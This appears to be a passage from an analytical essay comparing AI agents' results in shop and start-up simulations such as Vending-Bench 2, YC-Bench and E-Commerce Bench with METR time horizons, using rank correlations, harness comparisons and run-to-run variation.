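In these failures, as in the breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench, one false belief ended the agent's useful work, even though the models were much stronger. But an inactive agent can still succeed. In MerchantBench's other harness, Qwen3.7-Max took only 22% of its opportunities to act in its least active month, yet it had the highest average score of any model.

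A more common problem on StoreBench's short tasks was failing to reorder. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found that agents bought too little stock, or bought it too late, in 26% of these runs. In 60 of the 693 runs, the agent never ordered anything, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the agent in 41 of those.

### Contracts designed to fail

About a third of the clients in YC-Bench are dishonest. They offer good pay, but after the agent accepts a contract, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised pay. The agent can identify these clients only by noticing that their contracts keep failing.

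On average, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Gemini 3 Flash finished with $394,000, and seven of the 12 models ended below their starting $200,000. Of the 36 runs, 14 went bankrupt. He et al. attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to dishonest clients.

Poor use of employees was another common reason for missed deadlines. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to work on one contract at a time, but on turn 8 it accepted four. If the whole team completes 40 units of work an hour and each contract needs 800 units within 63 working hours, one contract takes 20 hours. Four contracts at once take 80 hours because the employees divide their time, so all four miss the deadline.

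Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its three runs, and Grok 4.20 also went bankrupt twice. In one case, Grok correctly wrote in its notes that it had a month's money left and should avoid a particular client, but then accepted a contract from another client whose contracts had always failed. Both models had worked out what to do but didn't do it, much like the inventory agents that noticed a problem but ordered badly.

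### How much memory and the harness matter

YC-Bench keeps only the last 20 turns in the context window, along with a scratchpad that the agent sees on every turn. The YC-Bench paper calls use of this scratchpad the strongest predictor of success. Calculated from the paper's published averages, the rank correlation between how often models write in the scratchpad and how much money they make is about 0.66. That doesn't show that taking notes causes success, since stronger models may take more notes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote almost as often as Opus 4.6 but lost money.

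Keeping more history helped only up to a point. He and colleagues tested four models with 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns of history. Three did best with 30 and GPT-5.4 with 20, and all four got worse beyond their best setting. With 30 turns, GPT-5.4 completed over 60% less work because it gave fewer commands per turn. The exact optimum is uncertain because each setting had only three runs. Still, the results are further evidence that a larger context window alone doesn't prevent poor decisions.

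E-Commerce Bench supports the same conclusion. Its harness removes old text once the history reaches 120,000 tokens, and agents can save up to 20 notes. GPT-5.5 lost about 28 windows' worth of text per run and came third, while Kimi K2.6 lost three and a half and came third from last. Agents that do more work produce more text, so this comparison can't measure the harm from forgetting. The models used only 2.1% of their tool calls on notes, which may be one reason they didn't remember good prices.

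The choice of harness made a larger difference. Shi and colleagues ran every model in ReAct, a simple loop with access to the shop's tools, and in Hermes, which adds planning, long-term memory and the ability to run code.

| Mean final net assets (CNY) | ReAct | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20,660 | 59,460 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40,890 | 52,930 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25,730 | 42,320 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31,890 | 35,560 |
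| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20,740 | 29,420 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14,470 | 24,690 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24,990 | 23,960 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,560 | 16,710 |

Average net assets were 53% higher with Hermes, and the leading model changed. Qwen3.7-Max's improvement is uncertain because its coefficient of variation with Hermes was 0.55 over three runs, compared with 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct.

StoreBench's scores changed even more, but there are several possible reasons for this. Profit, measured on a scale set by fixed strategies, counts for 70% of the score. Shipping on time and handling returns count for 20%, and attending to the shop counts for 10%.

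| | Short tasks | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.971 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.496 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.783 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 0.862 |

The full-year runs differed from the short tasks in several ways, so the results don't show that a year is easier than a month. The full-year runs used Claude Code, a widely used commercial harness, instead of the open-source harness goose, and allowed more reasoning. They also had none of the supplier failures and other shocks that the researchers built into most of the short tasks. Raghuvanshi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the harness. The profit part of the score is also capped, so the top four models have nearly the same scores for the full year.

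### Fixed strategies and human shopkeepers

A fixed strategy called smart-triage scored 0.764 on StoreBench's short tasks, more than any model. Over the full year, it scored about the same, but six of the seven models beat it. In Business Arena, the best fixed strategy made $436,195, more than twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's average. It used only information available to the agents, but the people who wrote it had also built the simulation. In MerchantBench, a simpler program that restocks the shop using a daily market report finished with 24,480 CNY, and six of the eight models beat it with Hermes.

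*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is another start-up simulation. It runs for 500 days, with $1 million in starting cash. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made a profit in their best runs, and every model did worse than a rule-based program.

Comparisons with people give mixed results. MerchantBench's three human participants had never run an online shop, yet they averaged 217,610 CNY, nearly four times the best model's score. They earned more because they handled almost five times as many orders as Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, although they made less on each one (about 23 CNY, compared with 29).

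On StoreBench's short tasks, people with e-commerce experience averaged 0.708, just above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.700. But the researchers had replaced three completed human attempts, two of them with coached retries. With the earliest attempts, the human average falls to 0.656, below both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

StoreBench also shows that direct training can improve business scores. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, on five short shop tasks. Its average score on the 11 other tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of profitable runs rose from 3% to 72%. Most of the gain came from shipping orders on time and handling returns, while pricing and restocking improved little. The researchers cite METR's seven-month doubling time as background but don't compare their scores with time horizons. If developers train models on shop simulations, business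 results could improve without a matching rise in the time horizon for software work.

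## Whether longer time horizons go with longer survival, higher profits and the same ranking

No published study appears to have compared METR's time horizons with results in business simulations, so the correlations and estimates below are new calculations from published figures. They cover few models because METR doesn't have the capacity to test every notable release.

This table lists ten models with both a time horizon and a Vending-Bench score. The horizons come from Wikipedia's article *METR*, which collects METR's figures for the first two task suites.

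| | Release | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | First Vending-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min | 6 min | $335 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | 30 min | 20 min | $2,218 | |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | $1,843 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | $2,077 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 40 min | | $789 | |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 1 h 49 min | | $4,694 | |
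| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | $3,579 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | | 3 h 57 min | | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | | $4,967 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | | 11 h 59 min | | $8,018 |

The TH1.1 column seems to mix figures from before and after METR's March 2026 correction. Wikipedia gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in its table but 14 hours 30 minutes in its text. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, too little to change the order of the last three models.

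### Twenty-seven hours of shopkeeping

Survival rose with the time horizon in the first Vending-Bench. GPT-4o, with a horizon of nine minutes, kept selling for 50% of its average run. The figure was 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a horizon of 30 minutes, and 99.5% for Grok 4, with 1 hour 49 minutes. GPT-5, which had the longest horizon of the four, kept selling to the end. Four models would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, but each model is also newer than the one before.

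The length of the horizons is harder to reconcile with these results. The human participant in Backlund and Petersson's study took about 4.5 minutes per simulated day, so a full year would take roughly 27 hours at that pace. METR's page lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, and the model's curve puts its chance of completing a 27-hour task at only 12%. Yet even GPT-5's worst run finished well above the starting $500.

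If the five runs were independent, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 1 in 45,000. But repeated runs of the same task usually have the same outcome in METR's data, so the five are closer to a single success that had a 12% chance. In a second case, Claude Opus 4.6's curve gives a 38% chance of success at 27 hours, and its worst run in Vending-Bench 2 must have ended with at least $2,500.

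The results make more sense if shopkeeping is a series of short tasks. GPT-5's curve gives about a 94% chance of success on a 4.5-minute task. If each day were one such task, a year would have about 344 good days and 21 bad ones. If a single bad day ended the business, the chance of lasting the year would be less than one in a billion, so a shop must survive most bad days. An agent that forgets to restock on Tuesday can do it on Wednesday and lose a day's sales.

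A time horizon for shopkeeping would be much longer than the one for software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a method for estimating horizons from benchmarks that publish only an overall success rate. It assumes that the slope β of the success curve is about 0.6, the average on METR's original tasks, and finds the horizon that would produce the observed rate. GPT-5 succeeded in all five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. If the job takes 27 hours, a 48% rate implies that GPT-5's shopkeeping horizon is at least about 25 hours, eleven times its software horizon.

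Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in three of five runs, which lasted about 124 days on average, or about nine hours of human work. The same method gives a time horizon of about 15 hours. This estimate is very uncertain, but even the low end of its range is over an hour, more than twice the model's 30-minute horizon on software tasks.

### How far to trust the 27 hours

The estimate is based on one afternoon's work by one beginner, whereas METR uses skilled professionals in the relevant field. The session included finding the first suppliers, which an operator does only once, so later days may have gone faster. But Vending-Bench 2 would take a person longer because its suppliers are harder to deal with and its customers complain.

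None of this seems enough to change the conclusion. If the true figure is 9 hours of human work instead of 27, GPT-5's chance of success rises to about 25%, and if it is 81 hours, the chance falls to 5%. The first Vending-Bench also stopped after 2,000 messages, so GPT-5's runs may have covered less than a year. But Grok 4's runs averaged about 326 days, or 24 hours of human work, and its curve implies a 14% chance of success at that length.

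The definition of success matters more. METR's tasks have a scoring program that decides whether the work is good enough, but the vending machine simulation has no set threshold for success. GPT-5 finished with more than $500 every time, but never reached the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn. If success means reaching $63,000, GPT-5's results are close to what its software horizon predicts for a 27-hour task. Part of the gap between 2 hours and 25 hours comes from counting survival as success, which is an easy standard to meet.

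Shopkeeping may not have a meaningful time horizon. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (β below 0.25). A year is about 2.4 doublings longer than 67 days. If agents that last 67 days nearly always last the year, their odds of failure hardly rise with length, and METR would exclude the benchmark. Andon Labs could check this by running the same models for one month, three months and a year.

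Survival in other simulations depends on more than the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which made a profit in every Vending-Bench 2 run, went bankrupt in two of its five runs in E-Commerce Bench, where customers' payments arrive late. In RetailBench, GPT-5.2 outlasted Kimi K2 Thinking by 4 to 27 days with all four harnesses. GPT-5.2 also has the longer horizon, at 6 hours 34 minutes on TH1.1 compared with 58 minutes on TH1.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, but its RetailBench results probably come from single runs.

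### Ranking on the first Vending-Bench

Five models from 2025 have both a TH1.0 horizon and a published average in the first Vending-Bench. From longest horizon to shortest, they are GPT-5, Grok 4, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By net worth the order is Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four models are one place out and Gemini 2.5 Pro is last on both lists, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is

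1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Five models in random order would produce a correlation at least this high about one time in 15. The result is also sensitive to which models are included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a shorter horizon than any of the five but earned more than three of them, and adding it lowers the correlation to 0.54. Adding a seventh model, GPT-4o, which ranks last on both lists, raises it to 0.71. Including a very weak model makes the two lists look more alike, but it doesn't show how well horizons separate strong models.

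Variation between runs could change these figures a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average has a standard error of at least $700. If that average had been $700 lower, the model would have ranked fifth of six, and the correlation would be 0.83 instead of 0.54. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 are only $141 apart, and swapping their ranks would raise the correlation to 0.66.

The 80% horizon matches earnings less closely, although it might seem more sensible to use because a business needs an agent that rarely fails. The correlation for the five models falls from 0.8 to 0.36. Grok 4 earned the most but had an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes, below those of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.

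The models may not match exactly either. METR tested a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google had been releasing earlier versions since March, and the leaderboard doesn't show which one Andon Labs ran. METR also reports two horizons for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19 minutes for the June 2024 version and 30 minutes for the October one. Both are shorter than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 minutes, so the ranking is the same with either version.

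### Ranking on Vending-Bench 2

Only three models in the table have both a TH1.1 horizon and a Vending-Bench 2 score. Claude Opus 4.6 is first on both. Claude Opus 4.5 has a longer horizon than Gemini 3 Pro but earned $511 less. The rank correlation is 0.5, and ranking three models at random would give a correlation of 0.5 or higher half the time.

Neither list ranks the three models reliably. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. METR (2026) put the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the point estimate, or about 12 hours, in its announcement of TH1.1. The two intervals therefore overlap from 5.3 to about 12 hours. The $511 difference is also small for averages of five runs, since most of the models in September's top ten had ± figures above $1,000.

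GPT-5.2 is the obvious fourth model to add. Its horizon falls between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It was not in September's top ten, so if Andon Labs tested it, it earned less than Opus 4.6. The correlation for the four models would be 0.8 if GPT-5.2 earned more than Gemini 3 Pro, 0.4 if it earned less than Gemini 3 Pro but more than Opus 4.5, and 0.2 if it earned the least.

The new TH2 suite adds one rough figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. GPT-6 Astra therefore has the longest horizon, and it also has the highest earnings, at $15,515. Across GPT-6 Astra and the three TH1.1 models, the correlation between horizon and earnings is 0.8, although this combines horizons from two task suites.

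METR's log of TH1.1 measurements, which ends in May 2026, includes only one of September's top ten models on Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon, and most of the other top earners came out later. TH1.1 couldn't have ranked many of them anyway, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Vending-Bench 2 scores within the top ten ranged from about $7,300 to $15,500, so the simulation distinguishes models best in the range where TH1.1 measurements become unreliable.

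### Is it only that newer models are better?

Models released later tend to have longer horizons and earn more, so the two could agree without any closer connection. A partial correlation removes the part of the agreement that release dates account for. If r(h,e) is the rank correlation between horizon and earnings, r(h,d) the one between horizon and release date, and r(e,d) the one between earnings and release date, it is

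( r(h,e) − r(h,d) × r(e,d) ) / √( (1 − r(h,d)²) × (1 − r(e,d)²) )

The result for the five models from 2025 depends on which Gemini 2.5 Pro Andon Labs tested.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro from June | Gemini 2.5 Pro from March |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon and earnings | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Horizon and release date | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Earnings and release date | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Horizon and earnings, without release date | 0.69 | −0.05 |

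Most of the agreement remains if the model was the June preview, but none remains if it was the March release. In that case, release dates alone would have predicted earnings better than METR's measurements did. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet included, the figure falls from 0.54 to 0.37 using the June date and to −0.09 using the March date. Because the result can depend on one model's release date, these data can't show that the time horizon adds any information beyond release date.

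Comparing models of nearly the same age avoids the problem. The table has five pairs of models that came out in the same month or consecutive months.

| | Ratio of horizons | Did the model with the longer horizon earn more? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and Claude Opus 4 | 1.1 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 1.3 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4 | No |

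The model with the longer horizon earned more in two of the five pairs, which is no better than chance. In those two pairs, the horizons differed by a factor of more than two. In the other three, they differed by a factor of 1.4 or less, a difference well within METR's margin of error. Horizons may therefore predict earnings when the gap is large, but both of the pairs that suggest this include Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

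### A general ability factor

Some models may be better at most things, including writing software and running a shop. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one attempt to measure this kind of general ability. Nguyen and Fithian describe it as a major alternative to time horizons, though its units are harder to interpret because they aren't tied to human time.

If general ability explains the agreement, the index should predict earnings at least as well as the horizon does. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores for three models that also have Vending-Bench 2 results.

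| | General index | Software index | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | $15,515 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | $5,422 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | | $9,619 |

The rank correlation between the general index and earnings is 0.5, as weak as the result for three models with TH1.1 horizons. The software column is more informative because METR's tasks are mostly software work. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by three points in that column but earned about a third as much from its vending machine. Run-to-run luck can't plausibly explain a difference of $10,000. Fable 5.1 also earned slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had almost a year earlier.

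Like Fable 5.1, other Fable models did poorly in this simulation. Claude Fable 5 earned less than Claude Opus 4.7 at every effort setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in November. These models do better in some other simulations. Fable 5 came second in E-Commerce Bench and third in Business Arena. A general factor would explain why most newer models earn more than those of 2024, but not why the Fable models do so much worse in this simulation than in others.

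A proper test would need index scores, horizons and earnings for each of at least a dozen models, ideally of similar age. Researchers could then check whether the horizon still predicts earnings among models with the same index score. Three models are too few for that, and the horizons of the newest ones are the least certain.

### Dollars per doubling

Horizons grow exponentially, while the best Vending-Bench 2 score has risen along a nearly straight line. Combining the two trends gives an exchange rate. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at 3.6 months, and Andon Labs' line rises by $822 a month, so each doubling of the horizon goes with about

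3.6 × $822 ≈ $3,000

of extra earnings. The TH1.1 doubling times of 89 and 131 days give about $2,400 and $3,500. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor, such as the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, doesn't affect the rate, because it leaves the number of doublings between two models unchanged.

Individual models fit the rate only roughly. This table counts a work week as 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

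| | Doublings | Extra earnings | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | $2,539 | $1,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | $3,051 | $2,600 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra | 3.3 | $10,037 | $3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.7 | $7,497 | $4,300 |

The match between the third row and the $3,000 estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both set earnings records and so help to define Andon Labs' line. Also, when any two quantities rise over the same year, we can calculate how much one rises per doubling of the other, whether or not one causes the other. For example, if the price of eggs had risen by ten cents a month, it would have risen by 36 cents per doubling of the horizon.

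The rate also gives absurd results when extended. GPT-6 Astra is about $47,500 short of Andon Labs' $63,000. At $3,000 per doubling, closing that gap would take 16 doublings, which would lengthen a 40-hour horizon to well over a thousand working years. Running a vending machine well takes cheap suppliers, popular goods and good prices, and surely doesn't require the ability to complete a thousand-year software project.

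A different reading of the same data avoids this. If the best balance triples every year, as it did in the benchmark's first year, earnings also grow exponentially, and each doubling of the horizon multiplies them by about 1.4. At that rate, earnings should have grown by a factor of 3.0 from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra and 1.5 from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The actual factors were 2.8 and 1.6. A model would then need a horizon only about four doublings longer than GPT-6 Astra's to reach $63,000. One year of scores is too little to tell which reading is right.

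The shape of either curve has little meaning by itself. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like a thermometer's degrees, so the same models can form a straight line on one scale and a curve on another. The dollar results depend on the machine's twelve slots and the simulation's sales equations, while the time horizons depend on which tasks METR chose. Nguyen and Fithian also found that multiplying the hours by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Comparing the order of the models is safer than comparing the distances between them.

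### Does the spread between runs shrink?

Results have become more consistent relative to earnings as horizons have grown. The coefficient of variation was at least 0.71 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first Vending-Bench. In Vending-Bench 2, it was at most 0.38 for Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 0.15 for GPT-6 Astra. This fits the prediction that models with longer horizons have less variable results, although the figures come from two versions of the benchmark.

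However, much of the change comes from higher earnings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results had a standard deviation of about $1,600. If the ± figures on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard are standard errors, GPT-6 Astra's results have a standard deviation of $2,400, which is larger in dollars but small compared with their average of $15,515.

The same effect is clearer in Business Arena because it has ten runs per model in a single simulation. The rank correlation between high earnings and low variation is 0.88. Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 have almost the same standard deviation, about $28,000, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's average is six times as high, so its coefficient of variation is 0.22 and MiniMax M2.5's is 1.34. In E-Commerce Bench, where standard deviations differ much more, the correlation is only 0.32. It is lower because Kimi K2.6 earned consistently little, while GPT-5.5 earned a lot in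 some runs and went bankrupt in others.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a single time horizon, but its results vary much more in some benchmarks than in others. Their coefficient of variation is at most 0.38 in Vending-Bench 2 and is 0.34 in Business Arena, but reaches 1.03 in E-Commerce Bench. A model's consistency therefore depends heavily on how easily one bad decision can ruin the business, as an order of unsellable stock can in E-Commerce Bench.

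### Do the simulations agree with each other?

A ranking by time horizon can closely match the rankings from two simulations only if those two rankings are similar. This table gives the rank correlation between pairs of simulations for the models they have in common. It uses GLM 5.2's high-effort result in E-Commerce Bench and, for two other models, counts the preview version as the same model.

| | Models in common | Rank correlation |
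|---|---|---|
| Business Arena and MerchantBench (ReAct) | 6 | 1.00 |
| E-Commerce Bench and MerchantBench (ReAct) | 6 | 0.77 |
| E-Commerce Bench and Business Arena | 13 | 0.43 |
| Business Arena and MerchantBench (Hermes) | 6 | 0.37 |
| E-Commerce Bench and MerchantBench (Hermes) | 6 | 0.26 |
| Vending-Bench 2 and Business Arena | 4 | 0.20 |
| Vending-Bench 2 and E-Commerce Bench | 5 | 0.00 |
| StoreBench (short tasks) and E-Commerce Bench | 5 | −0.70 |
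| StoreBench (short tasks) and Business Arena | 5 | −0.70 |

The rankings from Alibaba's three simulations agree best with each other, at least when MerchantBench uses the simple ReAct harness. Part of this agreement may come from shared data and similar designs. The Vending-Bench 2 ranking has almost nothing in common with theirs. Five models appear in both Vending-Bench 2 and E-Commerce Bench. Of these, Claude Opus 4.7 earned the most in Vending-Bench 2 but came fourth in E-Commerce Bench. GPT-5.5 came last in Vending-Bench 2 and second in E-Commerce Bench.

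Including weaker performers doesn't make the two benchmarks' rankings agree. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 all ranked below September's top ten in Vending-Bench 2. If they are counted as tied for last place, the correlation between Vending-Bench 2 and E-Commerce Bench across the eight models is about −0.2.

The negative correlations for StoreBench come partly from two models whose ranks reversed. Of the five shared models, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in both of the other simulations and last in StoreBench, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last in those two and first in StoreBench. StoreBench caps the profit part of its score and also rewards routine work, so a model that trades very well but neglects that work loses points there and still makes a large profit in E-Commerce Bench. With only five models, two reversals this large are enough to make the correlation strongly negative.

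MerchantBench's ranking of eight models depends on which of two harnesses they use. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.52, and Qwen3.7-Max moves from sixth with ReAct to first with Hermes. METR also chooses a suitable harness for each model before measuring its time horizon, so a model's horizon and business score may come from different harnesses as well as different tasks.

These disagreements put a mathematical limit on any single predictor. If two simulations have a rank correlation of r with each other, a third list that matches both equally well can have a correlation with each of at most

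√( (1 + r) / 2 )

The limit is 0.71 for Vending-Bench 2 and E-Commerce Bench, where r is 0, and 0.39 for StoreBench and E-Commerce Bench. A list could match one simulation in a pair more closely than the limit only by matching the other less closely. These limits apply to the published scores. More runs might bring the simulations' rankings closer together, since chance alone makes neighbouring models swap places.

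Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 15 models in Business Arena but 14th of 18 in E-Commerce Bench. METR added a time horizon for the model in April 2026, but whatever its value, it can't correctly predict both rankings.
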